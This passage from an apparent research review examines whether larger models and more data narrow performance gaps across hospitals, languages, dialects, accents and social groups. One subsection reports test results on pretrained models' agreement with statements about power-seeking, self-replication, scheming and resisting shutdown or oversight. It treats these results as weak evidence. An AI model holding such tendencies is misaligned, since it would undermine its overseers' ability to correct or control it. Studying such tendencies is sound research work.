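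The likely cause is that diseases are more common at some hospitals than at others. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one of the four X-ray collections, but in only 1.3% of those in another. Once a developer merges the collections, knowing which hospital an image comes from helps to predict pneumonia, although it doesn't help to identify which patients within a hospital are ill. Networks recognise the source very easily, and one could tell one pair of collections from the other pair 99.6% of the time from a patch of just 8 by 8 pixels.

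In 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell, the networks improved on patients for whom the hospital suggests the right answer and got worse on the others. This is strong evidence that they were using the hospital to make their predictions. But the networks were also already weak. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was only 16%, presumably because the networks rarely predicted such a rare disease. A lower threshold for reporting a disease might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

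Compton and colleagues then discarded healthy patients until both hospitals had the same disease rate. This balancing improved 45 of the 47 harmful mergers, but only 33 of them did better than training on a single hospital. It also worsened results in 26 of the 61 comparisons where merging had not hurt, probably because it removed useful data.

### The Data Addition Dilemma

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) studies how a hospital that has used all its own records can choose which other hospitals' records to add. The study used records from intensive-care units at 12 American hospitals to train models that predicted which patients would die. Each hospital supplied 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing.

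To measure how similar two hospitals are, they trained a simple classifier to guess which of the two a patient came from. If it does little better than chance, the hospitals are similar. They then added data to the training set for hospital 199 in three ways:

| Training data | AUC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 only | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture from all the other hospitals | 0.842 |
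| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

Adding data from three hospitals of equal size to hospital 199's data makes the training set four times as large but cuts hospital 199's share to a quarter. The extra patients make the model's estimates more precise, but they also make the training data less similar to the patients the model will be used on. Shen and colleagues prove that a new source increases the mismatch between training and test data if it differs enough from the test data. A larger mismatch raises a theoretical upper limit on the error, but does not always raise the error itself. At hospital 443, for example, one kind of neural network improved slightly even when data from the three least similar hospitals was added.

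The similarity score was a useful but weak guide. The difference it measured between two hospitals had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC when a model was trained at one and tested at the other. Differences in patients' age, sex and race, or in death rates, did not significantly predict this change.

Adding data from other hospitals had inconsistent effects on subgroups. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy at hospital 443 from 58.3% to 83.3%. At hospital 199, the same strategy lowered it from 75.0% to 50.0%, although the overall AUC rose. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to small samples. Each hospital had only 400 test patients, so both changes could be largely noise.

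### Which groups gain from a larger share?

Developers often try to help a group by raising its share of the training data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found that this helps some groups but has no effect on others. They retrained the last layer of models already trained on chest X-rays, skin images or online comments. They kept the amount of retraining data constant and varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

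They fitted a straight line to each result, because power-law curves like those of Rolf and colleagues changed too much with small changes in the data. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means accuracy rises by about 14 points as the share rises from 0 to 100%. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the retraining data included any. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it was trained on none from that source.

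Three common explanations did not account for these differences. How much a group's results depended on its share of the training data did not consistently correlate with how rare the group was in the original training data, how badly the original model did on it, or how uneven its labels were. For example, patients with medical support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data, yet increasing their share did not improve the model's results on them.

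A better predictor was how far apart the groups lay in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for each input before the last layer. Alloula and colleagues compared inputs with the same label from two groups and measured the total variation distance between them, ε. It is 0 if the two sets of representations have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. They proved that if two training sets differ only in the groups' shares, and only the last layer is retrained, then

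change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

Intuitively, if the model represents ill men and ill women in the same way, any rule the last layer learns from men will work equally well for women. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, such groups would presumably have a σ near zero.

In one test, researchers coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones. Retraining it without one colour made little difference, but accuracy on small digits fell sharply when the retraining data contained only large ones. The distance between small and large digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between the colours.

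The proof alone is not much use for prediction, since an ε of 0.17 still allows a change of 34 points. The experiments are more persuasive, because greater separation went with greater sensitivity on all the real datasets, including when Alloula and colleagues retrained the whole network or started from scratch. They also trained a model to keep its groups closer together, which reduced the separation by about 13% and the slope from 0.01 to 0.00. This is some evidence that separation affects sensitivity, but the effect was tiny.

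The method also worked on two large radiology models, each pretrained on more than a million images. Groups defined by imaging view or procedure were more separated than those defined by gender or race. As predicted, balancing the data by view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. A developer could measure the separation before deciding how to spend the data collection budget.

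However, these experiments redistributed a fixed amount of data, so they didn't test what happens when one group gains examples without another losing any. They also used coarse groups, so a finding that the share of white and non-white patients doesn't matter could hide large differences among non-white ethnic groups.

### One hundred billion images

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on 100 billion image-text pairs with models trained on random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion of those pairs. Every model in the main comparison processed 100 billion examples during training, so a model trained on the smallest dataset saw each image about 100 times. Keeping the number of examples processed fixed separates the effect of new data from the effect of compute.

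The table gives error rates for their largest model, which has about 600 million parameters. The low-resource languages, meaning those with little text online, are Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu.

| Task | 1 billion images | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding an image's English caption (COCO) | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
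| Recognising landmarks | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Recognising household items (Dollar Street) | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Guessing where a household photograph was taken (Dollar Street) | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Matching images and captions, high-resource languages | 53.4% | 43.1% | 41.8% |
| Matching images and captions, low-resource languages | 86.6% | 73.7% | 70.9% |

Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion images made no significant difference on the standard benchmarks, whose content is mostly Western, but produced a statistically significant improvement on tests of cultural diversity. Low-resource languages also gained more than high-resource ones, 2.8 points against 1.3, but the ratio of the two groups' error rates, which a relative scaling law tracks, stayed at about 1.7.

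Telugu shows why new data matters for rare groups. It appears on 0.036% of the pages, or roughly 360,000 examples in the smallest dataset and 36 million in the largest. With the smallest dataset, the model found the right Telugu caption for about 4% of images, and training it more than 30 times as long did not help. With the largest, the same increase in training raised its accuracy from 7.5% to 34.7%. Adding parameters also improved Telugu accuracy with the largest dataset but made almost no difference with the smallest.

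"Cultural diversity" covers several abilities here, and the biggest gains were in guessing where a photograph was taken. Guessing locations requires a model to notice regional differences, but doesn't show that the model works equally well for people in every region. Recognition of household items improved by only 1.2 points in the largest model and worsened by 0.9 points in the middle-sized one. The gap in accuracy between items from the richest and poorest homes barely changed, going from 33.0 to 32.1 points in the largest model and from 29.8 to 30.4 in the middle-sized one.

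Increasing the share of low-resource languages in the training data reduced error on them more than adding data did. Wang and colleagues repeated existing examples from each of the seven languages until it made up 1% of the training examples. With 10 billion images, this cut the middle-sized model's error on these languages from 77.1% to 72.0%. Using ten times as much data without this change cut it to 75.0%. The repetition raised error on high-resource languages by less than one percentage point.

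Repeating the same examples has limits, though. Maori appears on about 0.001% of the pages, or roughly 100,000 of the 10 billion examples, so the model would have trained on each one around 10,000 times. The model's error in finding the image for a Maori caption fell only from 99.6% to 96.3%.

### What quality filters remove

Most developers filter web data before training, often by using an existing CLIP model to discard images whose text seems not to match. Wang and colleagues tested the effect on three training sets of 5 billion images each. These are the middle-sized model's average error rates after it had processed 30 billion examples:

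| Training set | Standard Western benchmarks | Cultural diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of English data | 23.2% | 49.5% |
| English data chosen by CLIP | 22.1% | 55.0% |
| Data chosen by a filter trained on raw web data | 23.4% | 61.8% |

The trade-off from using CLIP's filter worsened with more training. After 1 billion examples, the filter lowered error on the Western benchmarks by 3.4 points and raised it on the cultural ones by 0.8. After 30 billion, it lowered error on the Western benchmarks by only 1.1 points and raised it on the cultural ones by 5.5. Much of the added error on the cultural benchmarks again came from guessing locations. On household items, the second filter did slightly better than the random sample.

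A filter's quality scores depend on the data it was trained on. CLIP was trained mainly on English text, and *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that filtering with CLIP keeps a larger share of text in Western languages than in other languages, which were already scarce in the raw data. Similarly, *AboutMe* (2024) reports that a text filter's quality scores depend on which texts its developers choose as examples of good writing. Tools meant to keep only English can also remove English pages from outside English-speaking countries, especially pages from Asia.

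Restricting data to English lowers performance on some tests, even among images that pass a quality filter. In *No Filter* (2024), a model trained on 1 billion filtered images from around the world did 2.2 points better on Dollar Street and 2.5 points better on landmarks than one trained on the same number with English text. The global model did 0.6 points worse on ImageNet and 3.9 points worse at finding COCO captions.

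Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on curated data often have higher worst-group accuracy. One curated dataset, DFN-5B, gave the highest average accuracy both on ImageNet and on CelebA's worst group. But their tests, CelebA and UrbanCars, would not reveal a loss of Telugu captions or of photographs from poorer homes. They involve only hair colour and types of car, which are common in English-language web data, so a filter can remove mismatched captions and still leave many images of blond men and pickup trucks.

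Under the formula of Rolf and colleagues, the same filter can help one group and harm another, because filtering reduces n_g but may also reduce σ² by leaving cleaner examples. With p at 0.5, a filter that keeps half of a group's examples must cut σ² by 29% to leave the part of the error that depends on the group's own data unchanged. A filter that keeps a tenth of them must cut it by 68%. The most direct way to check this explanation would be to run both kinds of test on the same models, which neither Wang and colleagues nor Sarridis and colleagues did.

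## Do gaps between languages, dialects and accents close as models grow?

Larger models usually make fewer errors in almost every language, dialect and accent, but the gaps between groups can narrow or widen. In one set of controlled experiments, extra compute narrowed the gaps between academic subjects but widened the gap between US English and Nigerian or Sri Lankan English. In speech recognition, the largest version of a popular system had a smaller gap between ethnic groups than the smaller versions, but a much larger gap between accents.

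### How a ratio of errors changes with scale

The per-group formula of Rolf and colleagues requires a count of each group's training examples, which nobody has for, say, Nigerian English in a web crawl. Held and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only the errors. Their relative scaling law divides one group's power law by another's. For Nigerian and US English, it is

G(F) = E_Nigeria / E_US = γ × F^(Δβ),

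where F is the training compute, γ sets the initial disparity, and Δβ is the exponent for US English minus the one for Nigerian English. The ratio shrinks if Δβ is negative and grows if it is positive. Held and colleagues interpret the sign only when it is statistically significant.

For example, suppose the error on Nigerian English starts at 1.05 times the error on US English, and this ratio grows by 0.8% with each tenfold increase in compute. After four such increases, the ratio is 1.05 × 1.008⁴, or about 1.08. If the error on US English also falls by 10% with each increase, it goes from 1.00 to 0.66, while the error on Nigerian English goes from 1.05 to 0.71.

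Both errors fall by about a third. Even a ratio as small as 1.08 takes a lot of extra compute to remove, because errors fall slowly as compute grows. To bring the Nigerian English error down to the US error, a developer would need about three times as much compute at the start of this example and nearly seven times as much at the end.

### Academic subjects converged

To measure such ratios, Held and colleagues trained 255 language models, 85 on each of three text collections. CommonPile contains only public-domain and openly licensed text, DCLM Baseline is a filtered web crawl, and Nemotron-CC mixes web pages with machine-written paraphrases. Training compute ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. At each compute level, they tried different balances of parameters and tokens and used the best one for the scaling law, so parameters and tokens grew together. They measured error as loss in bits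 per byte.

The first test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. The table shows how far each group of subjects lagged behind science, technology, engineering and mathematics at the lowest and highest compute:

| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29% → 5% or less | 16% → 5% or less | 19% → 5% or less |
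| DCLM Baseline | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → none |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → none | 8% → none |

Every gap narrowed regardless of the training text, although the humanities still lagged by 12% for models trained on DCLM. Some of the convergence could come from the test format. Each question listed all the answer options, and the loss covered the full text of the correct one, so a model could lower the loss partly by learning to copy an option from the question.

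### Regional Englishes split

The second test used the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words from each country, collected in the same way. Held and colleagues used only the written texts. Loss fell for every variety, but the ratio to US English moved in different directions:

| Variety | Change in the ratio with each tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Canadian | Falls by 0.3–0.5% |
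| Singaporean | Changes by 0.1% or less |
| Nigerian | Rises by 0.3–0.8% |
| Sri Lankan | Rises by 0.5–0.9% |

Testing at a single scale can miss how gaps between dialects change as models grow. For models trained on CommonPile, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within one percentage point of each other. At 10²⁰ operations, Nigerian English was about 5% behind US English and Singaporean English about 2%. Among those trained on DCLM, the smallest models did worse on Canadian than on Sri Lankan English, while the largest did better on Canadian.

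The varieties that caught up tended to come from countries with more English speakers online. Across ten varieties, the correlation between the rate of catching up and the number of these speakers was 0.82 to 0.84, depending on the training text. If a variety's country had ten times as many of these speakers, each tenfold increase in compute narrowed its gap with US English by about 0.3–0.4 percentage points more. The starting gaps had no clear relationship with the number of speakers.

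This fits the idea that a group's share of the training data affects how fast its error falls. However, the comparison covers only ten varieties, and its population figures, which date from when the corpus was collected, are only a rough substitute for the amount of text in a modern web crawl. The corpus also includes only people with at least a high-school education, and the gaps could be larger for other speakers.

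A model can reach a lower loss on a dialect without being able to recognise it. *DialectLLM* (2026) tested whether models can identify the English dialect of a conversation, and found that accuracy rose with model size and then levelled off. Even the largest models were biased towards dialects with plenty of training text, especially when the speaker was Canadian. Canadian English may be both easy to predict and hard to identify because it is similar to American and British English.

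### Model size moved the gaps, but more text did not

In the main experiments, larger models also trained on more text, so Held and colleagues ran two further sets to separate the two effects. When they added parameters but kept the number of training tokens fixed, the ratios between varieties of English changed much as before. When they kept a model at 40 million parameters and trained it on more tokens, performance on all the varieties improved together and the ratios hardly changed. The paper gives two different figures for the fixed number of tokens in the first set, 10 billion in the text and about 500 million in a figure caption.

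As models grew, performance on Canadian English caught up while performance on Nigerian English fell behind. Adding more text from the same source improved all varieties about equally, but this may not hold for larger models, because the model tested had only 40 million parameters and may have been too small to learn rare varieties. When Wang and colleagues trained models on up to 100 billion images, extra parameters hardly improved performance on Telugu until the dataset was large enough. Held and colleagues also did not test the effect of adding text specifically from Nigeria or Sri Lanka.

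### Agreement with risky statements

The third test applied the same method to AI risk. It drew on a collection of tests by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Each test measures the probability a model gives to answers that match a risky tendency. Held and colleagues grouped the tendencies into five clusters:

- **Self-improvement:** wanting more compute, parameters or capabilities.
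- **Influence:** wanting power, wealth or a large following.
- **Self-replication:** wanting to build other AIs with the same goals.
- **Scheming:** for example, pretending to want to help people.
- **Incorrigibility:** resisting shutdown, new goals or human oversight.

Answers in the first three clusters became more likely as compute increased. Scheming changed little, by between −0.06 and +0.02 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. Incorrigibility fell by 0.03 points with CommonPile, 0.29 with DCLM and 0.39 with Nemotron-CC. Relative to self-improvement, scheming and incorrigibility both became less likely with all three training texts.

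These figures are weak evidence about what AI systems will do. The models had only been pretrained, without the later training that makes a language model an assistant, and agreeing with a statement about power is very different from seeking power.

All three case studies also used far less compute than leading models do. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, that took almost 4 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 400,000 times the compute of the studies' largest runs. Held and colleagues fitted their curves over a hundredfold range of compute, so applying them to a model this large means extrapolating far beyond that range. They also note that researchers know little about how a difference in loss on a dialect affects how useful the model is to people who speak it.

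### When a language runs out of text

Gaps between languages are much larger than gaps between varieties of English. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, found little sign that this is because some languages are inherently harder for models to learn from additional text. They ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. When they trained separate models on English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, the curves of loss against compute were nearly parallel, which means a Δβ near zero in a relative scaling law.

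The curves for Hindi and Swahili then flattened, because there was too little text and the models had to train on the same pages many times. The formula that Longpre and colleagues use for repeated text has a ceiling. If a language has U tokens of distinct text and a model trains on D tokens in total, with D greater than U, the effective amount of data is

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ].

Here λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. However long training lasts, the effective amount of text can't exceed U × (1 + 1/λ). With a λ of 0.5, for example, the limit is three times the original text. A language with ample text can keep improving after another has reached its limit, so the ratio between their errors grows.

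Training one model on many languages brings in text from elsewhere, but the languages compete for its parameters. Longpre and colleagues describe the balance with

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β.

L is the loss on one language, K the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens per language. The other letters are fitted constants. A φ of 0.11 means that adding languages requires a somewhat larger model. A ψ of −0.04 means that each language then needs slightly less text of its own, because training on one language improves performance on others.

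According to this formula, a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without losing performance needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text. Each language then has 32% less text than before. Adding parameters offset the performance lost to extra languages better than adding text did. These results are averages over languages, though, so they don't show whether the weakest ones catch up.

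The choice of languages also matters in post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to perform tasks. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) found that adding more languages at this stage helped low-resource languages most, while performance on high-resource ones levelled off. The one clear exception was the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, which began to lose accuracy on one of the two tasks after four or five languages.

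*Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) tested how well multilingual CLIP models locate things in road scenes from descriptions in different languages. With a larger image encoder, the accuracy gap between high-resource and low-resource languages grew from 0.114 to 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper attributes this to the lack of training data in the low-resource languages.

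### Gaps in finished language models

Scores in finished models still closely follow the amount of text available. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, tested seven open models with 3.5 billion to 122 billion parameters in 63 languages. They grouped the languages into five tiers by how well the web represents them:

| Resource tier | Average score, understanding | Average score, reasoning |
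|---|---|---|
| 1 (least text) | 0.432 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.458 | 0.497 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.527 |
| 4 | 0.542 | 0.667 |
| 5 (most text) | 0.680 | 0.714 |

Not every test covers every language, so the averages are only roughly comparable. The order stayed the same when Uppadhyay and colleagues standardised the scores within each test, and largely the same languages were hardest for all seven models.

Features such as the amount of text, the script and the language family together accounted for 79% of the variation between languages in understanding and 92% in reasoning. The strongest single predictor was how closely a model's internal representation of a language resembled its representation of English. These results show that the gaps persist in 2026 models, but they don't show how model size affects the gaps, because the models also differed in training data and design.

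The table compares larger and smaller Anthropic models across generations. It gives each model's accuracy on translated MMLU questions as a percentage of its accuracy in English. Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, but Haiku is its line of smaller, cheaper models. The 3.5 columns are calculated from the raw scores in Anthropic's *Multilingual Support*. Anthropic later published the 4.5 scores as percentages of English accuracy.

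| Language | Haiku 3.5 | Sonnet 3.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.6% | 96.9% | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| Hindi | 80.1% | 89.3% | 92.4% | 96.7% |
| Bengali | 72.9% | 85.9% | 90.4% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 64.7% | 83.9% | 78.3% | 91.1% |
| Yoruba | 46.1% | 64.9% | 52.7% | 79.7% |

In both generations, the larger model's scores in other languages are closer to its English score than the smaller model's are, and the two sizes differ most in Swahili and Yoruba. The newer models also do better than the older ones, although they used extended thinking, which gives a model more time to reason before it answers. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the gaps may be smaller today.

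The larger model looks worse when the gap is measured as a ratio of error rates. Sonnet 3.5 got 9.9% of the English questions wrong and 41.5% of the Yoruba ones, 4.2 times as many. Haiku 3.5 got 18.5% and 62.4% wrong, a ratio of 3.4. Yoruba speakers are still much better off with Sonnet, which got 20.9 percentage points more of the Yoruba questions right. Haiku's ratio is lower partly because its English error rate is higher, since guessing would get about 75% of questions wrong and this roughly limits how high the Yoruba error rate can go.

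A model can have a higher average score than another and still vary more between languages. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) reanalysed published results for 13 older models. It divided each score by the score a typical model would get on the same task in the same language. GPT-4 had a higher average than mT5-Base and mBERT, two much smaller models fine-tuned for the tasks, but its results varied more between languages. Among OpenAI's models up to GPT-4, however, the newer and stronger ones varied less between languages.

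### Speech recognition in rare languages

Speech recognisers are usually judged by word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100% if the system inserts enough words.

In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters on 180,000 hours of speech in 150 languages, varying only model size. On the 50 languages with the least data, the average word error rate fell from 59% at 1 billion parameters to 45% at 9 billion. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models can make speech technology fairer.

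The error on those 50 languages fell by 24%. The same increase in size reduced error by 6–23% on separate tests in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Korean. This suggests that the ratio narrowed modestly, but the tests differ too much to measure the change precisely.

Larger models did not make up for missing training data. The training set had only one hour of Japanese speech with English translations, and larger models translated Japanese hardly any better than smaller ones. Quechua was not in the training data, and on Quechua speech the largest model, with 18 billion parameters, had a character error rate of 41.3%, worse than the smallest model's 36.9%. The largest model did better only when each model received three transcribed examples along with the recording, which lowered its error rate to 28.1% and the smallest model's to 34.5%.

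Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of data while keeping the model at 1 billion parameters. Performance in Korean, Polish and Dutch stopped improving between about 22,000 and 180,000 hours of speech from the same mix of sources. It improved considerably when they added another 180,000 hours from YouTube. Performance in some languages got worse with more data, probably because of interference between similar languages, such as Mandarin and Cantonese.

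### Ethnicity and accent

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine speech recognisers on about 43,000 English recordings. For ethnicity, they used recordings of Americans reading the same set of prompts, which rules out differences in vocabulary. For accent, they used volunteers' recordings from several countries. Their measure of unfairness is

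max/min ratio = highest word error rate of any group ÷ lowest word error rate of any group.

A ratio of 1 means equal error. The table shows three model families, including OpenAI's Whisper. The ratios cover all seven ethnic groups and all six accents, including those not shown.

| Model | Parameters | Error, Black speakers | Error, Asian speakers | Ethnicity ratio | Error, Indian accent | Error, Canadian accent | Accent ratio |
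|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 244 million | 18.6% | 4.6% | 4.04 | 17.6% | 6.3% | 3.23 |
| Whisper medium | 764 million | 12.4% | 3.8% | 3.28 | 13.2% | 4.2% | 3.15 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.5 billion | 10.2% | 3.3% | 3.13 | 19.0% | 3.6% | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 0.6 billion | 11.0% | 3.5% | 3.68 | 11.1% | 4.1% | 2.72 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.7 billion | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.03 | 7.8% | 4.6% | 1.82 |
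| Granite-Speech | 2 billion | 13.4% | 5.3% | 2.53 | 10.4% | 3.1% | 3.30 |
| Granite-Speech | 8 billion | 12.1% | 6.1% | 2.28 | 12.9% | 4.3% | 3.74 |

The ethnicity ratio fell with size in all three families, but Black speakers had the highest error with every model. The accent ratio fell for Qwen3-ASR, rose for Granite-Speech and jumped for the largest Whisper model.

The jump in Whisper's errors came from invented text. For one Indian speaker's sentence about an unpopular officer, large-v3 produced "the 1st day of the 1st day of" over and over. On Indian-accented speech, inserted words amounted to 3.2% of the correct transcript's length with the small model, 1.5% with the medium one and 9.6% with large-v3. All other errors together fell with each increase in size, from about 14% to 12% to 9%, so the larger models did get better at recognising what Indian speakers said.

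Size may not be the cause, because large-v3 also receives audio in a more detailed format than the two smaller models. Ginjala and colleagues argue that the way a system compresses audio affects accent gaps more than its size does. They compared two systems with about 2 billion parameters each. Qwen3-ASR, which compresses audio little, had an accent ratio of 1.82, while Granite-Speech, which compresses it heavily, had a ratio of 3.30. But Granite-Speech had the lower ratio for ethnicity, and the two systems were trained on different data.

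A model can have a low ratio because it does badly for every group. The older Wav2Vec2 had the lowest ethnicity ratio, 1.58, but its word error rate was 41.6% for Black speakers and 26.3% for White speakers. Similarly, blanking out 30% of the audio lowered every model's ethnicity ratio because error rates became high for everyone. Gaps may also be larger in everyday use than on clean recordings. Adding silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length raised Whisper small's accent ratio from 3.23 to 15.0.

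*Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (Swain, Maji and colleagues, 2025) also found very large accent gaps when it tested Whisper models on recorded conversations in 26 English accents. The average word error rate fell from 96.0% with the smallest model to 58.3% with the largest. The gap between the best and worst accents fell only from 124.0 points to 114.0, and it went up and down at the sizes in between. The gap can exceed 100 points only if a model inserts many extra words for at least one accent.

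Ordinary fine-tuning on conversations from the same collection lowered the largest model's average error to 26.7% and the difference to 30.1 points. After the same fine-tuning, the smallest model had an average error of 48.9% and a difference of 54.1 points, both lower than the largest model's without fine-tuning.

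## Do larger models treat social groups more evenly?

Larger models do not reliably treat social groups more evenly, although they usually make fewer errors for every group. In tests from 2024, some larger language models were better at predicting text in African American English but also linked its speakers more strongly to negative stereotypes. In other tests, greater size helped, harmed or made no clear difference, and training after pretraining often seemed to matter more.

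Accuracy *for* a group is fairly easy to measure because there is a correct answer. For example, a speech recogniser's transcript can be compared with what a Nigerian speaker said. Judgements *about* a group are harder to check because there is no correct answer to compare them with, such as when a model rates how employable the writer of a tweet is. Researchers therefore test for consistency by keeping the content the same, changing only the signal of who is speaking, and seeing whether the judgement changes.

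### The same message in two dialects

Linguists developed the matched-guise test, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers' character. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the test for language models. It uses 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. In one pair, the tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and the translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up".

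They inserted each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability that the model gave to each of 37 adjectives as the next word. The association between an adjective x and the dialect is

q(x) = average over all pairs of log [P(x | African American English tweet) / P(x | standard English tweet)].

A positive value means the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English. The text never mentions race, so Hofmann and colleagues call these associations covert. They measured overt associations by naming the person's race instead of quoting a tweet.

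The two kinds of association could be opposites. When Black people were named explicitly, GPT-4 associated them most strongly with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". It associated the dialect most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

Dialect also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, the models chose death over a life sentence for 27.7% of African American English users and 22.8% of standard English users. The trials were unrealistic and the tweets were unrelated to any crime, so these figures don't predict real verdicts, but they show that irrelevant wording can change a model's decision.

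### Model size and human feedback

To compare models of different sizes, Hofmann and colleagues used the adjectives that Americans most often applied to African Americans in a 1933 survey. A model's stereotype strength is the average association for those adjectives minus the average for the other adjectives. The table shows the smallest and largest versions of each older model, along with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a ratio of 2 means its perplexity is twice as high on African American English as on standard English.

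| Model | Parameters | Perplexity ratio | Covert stereotypes | Overt stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 120 million | 3.3 | 0.087 | 0.044 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 3.1 | 0.089 | 0.041 |
| RoBERTa | 130 million | 4.8 | 0.118 | −0.058 |
| RoBERTa | 360 million | 3.6 | 0.166 | −0.090 |
| T5 | 60 million | 2.8 | 0.005 | 0.088 |
| T5 | 2.8 billion | 2.1 | 0.113 | −0.091 |
| GPT-3, no human feedback | About 180 billion | – | 0.153 | 0.135 |
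| GPT-3.5, with human feedback | About 180 billion | 1.9 | 0.187 | −0.119 |

Within each of the GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 families, the models differ only in size. In all three families, the larger model predicted African American English better, and the gap with standard English narrowed. But covert stereotypes became stronger with size in RoBERTa and T5 and stayed about the same in GPT-2.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that larger models have more covert prejudice and less overt prejudice. Their evidence is limited. GPT-2 shows neither trend, and more than half of T5's increase in covert prejudice happened between its two smallest versions. The only very large model in their size comparison was GPT-3.5, which its developers had also trained with human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer.

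GPT-3 was trained without human feedback, and its overt stereotypes were stronger than those of any smaller model in the study, so size alone had not removed them. They disappeared in GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, while covert stereotypes did not change significantly. Human feedback probably corrected what GPT-3.5 wrote about race when someone mentioned it, but not its associations with the dialect.

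*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) also cites earlier work by Bai and colleagues in which larger models tended to show more implicit bias. Most of the models compared differed in training as well as size, but three were different sizes of Llama 2, and the two larger ones showed more bias than the smallest. All of these models are now old.

### Dialect in newer models

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini on the same pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The researchers then calculated Cohen's d, which is the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A Cohen's d of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

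When the models rated each tweet separately, they favoured standard English on nearly every trait, usually by a small or medium amount. Showing the models both versions together generally increased the difference, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. If employers use a model to rank applicants, its rankings may therefore be more biased than a test of one applicant at a time would suggest.

Naming the dialect made the side-by-side ratings from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini even more uneven. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that overt prejudice is weaker, but the two studies tested different things. The earlier one named a race without quoting any tweet, while the new one added a dialect label to a tweet already written in that dialect.

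Haq and Saldías compared the effects of stated identity and dialect on more than 24,000 responses from Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models were asked to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. When the user began by saying he was a Black man, the models refused more often, and their answers were less like the original text. When the instruction was in African American English instead, refusals fell almost to zero and the answers were closer to the original. These answers were also more negative in tone, especially about politics and religion.

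A model can thus serve users better by one measure and worse by another. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions themselves with help from a language model, so real speakers might get different results. Neither of these 2026 studies isolates scale, because the models they compare come from different developers and differ in training as well as size.

### Accents in spoken requests

Models that accept speech can also respond to a person's accent. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine of them on spoken multiple-choice questions and found them fairly robust to demographic factors, but sensitive to the language and to the order of the options. One of the nine, a Voxtral model, answered 79–81% of questions correctly with American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the options lowered its accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

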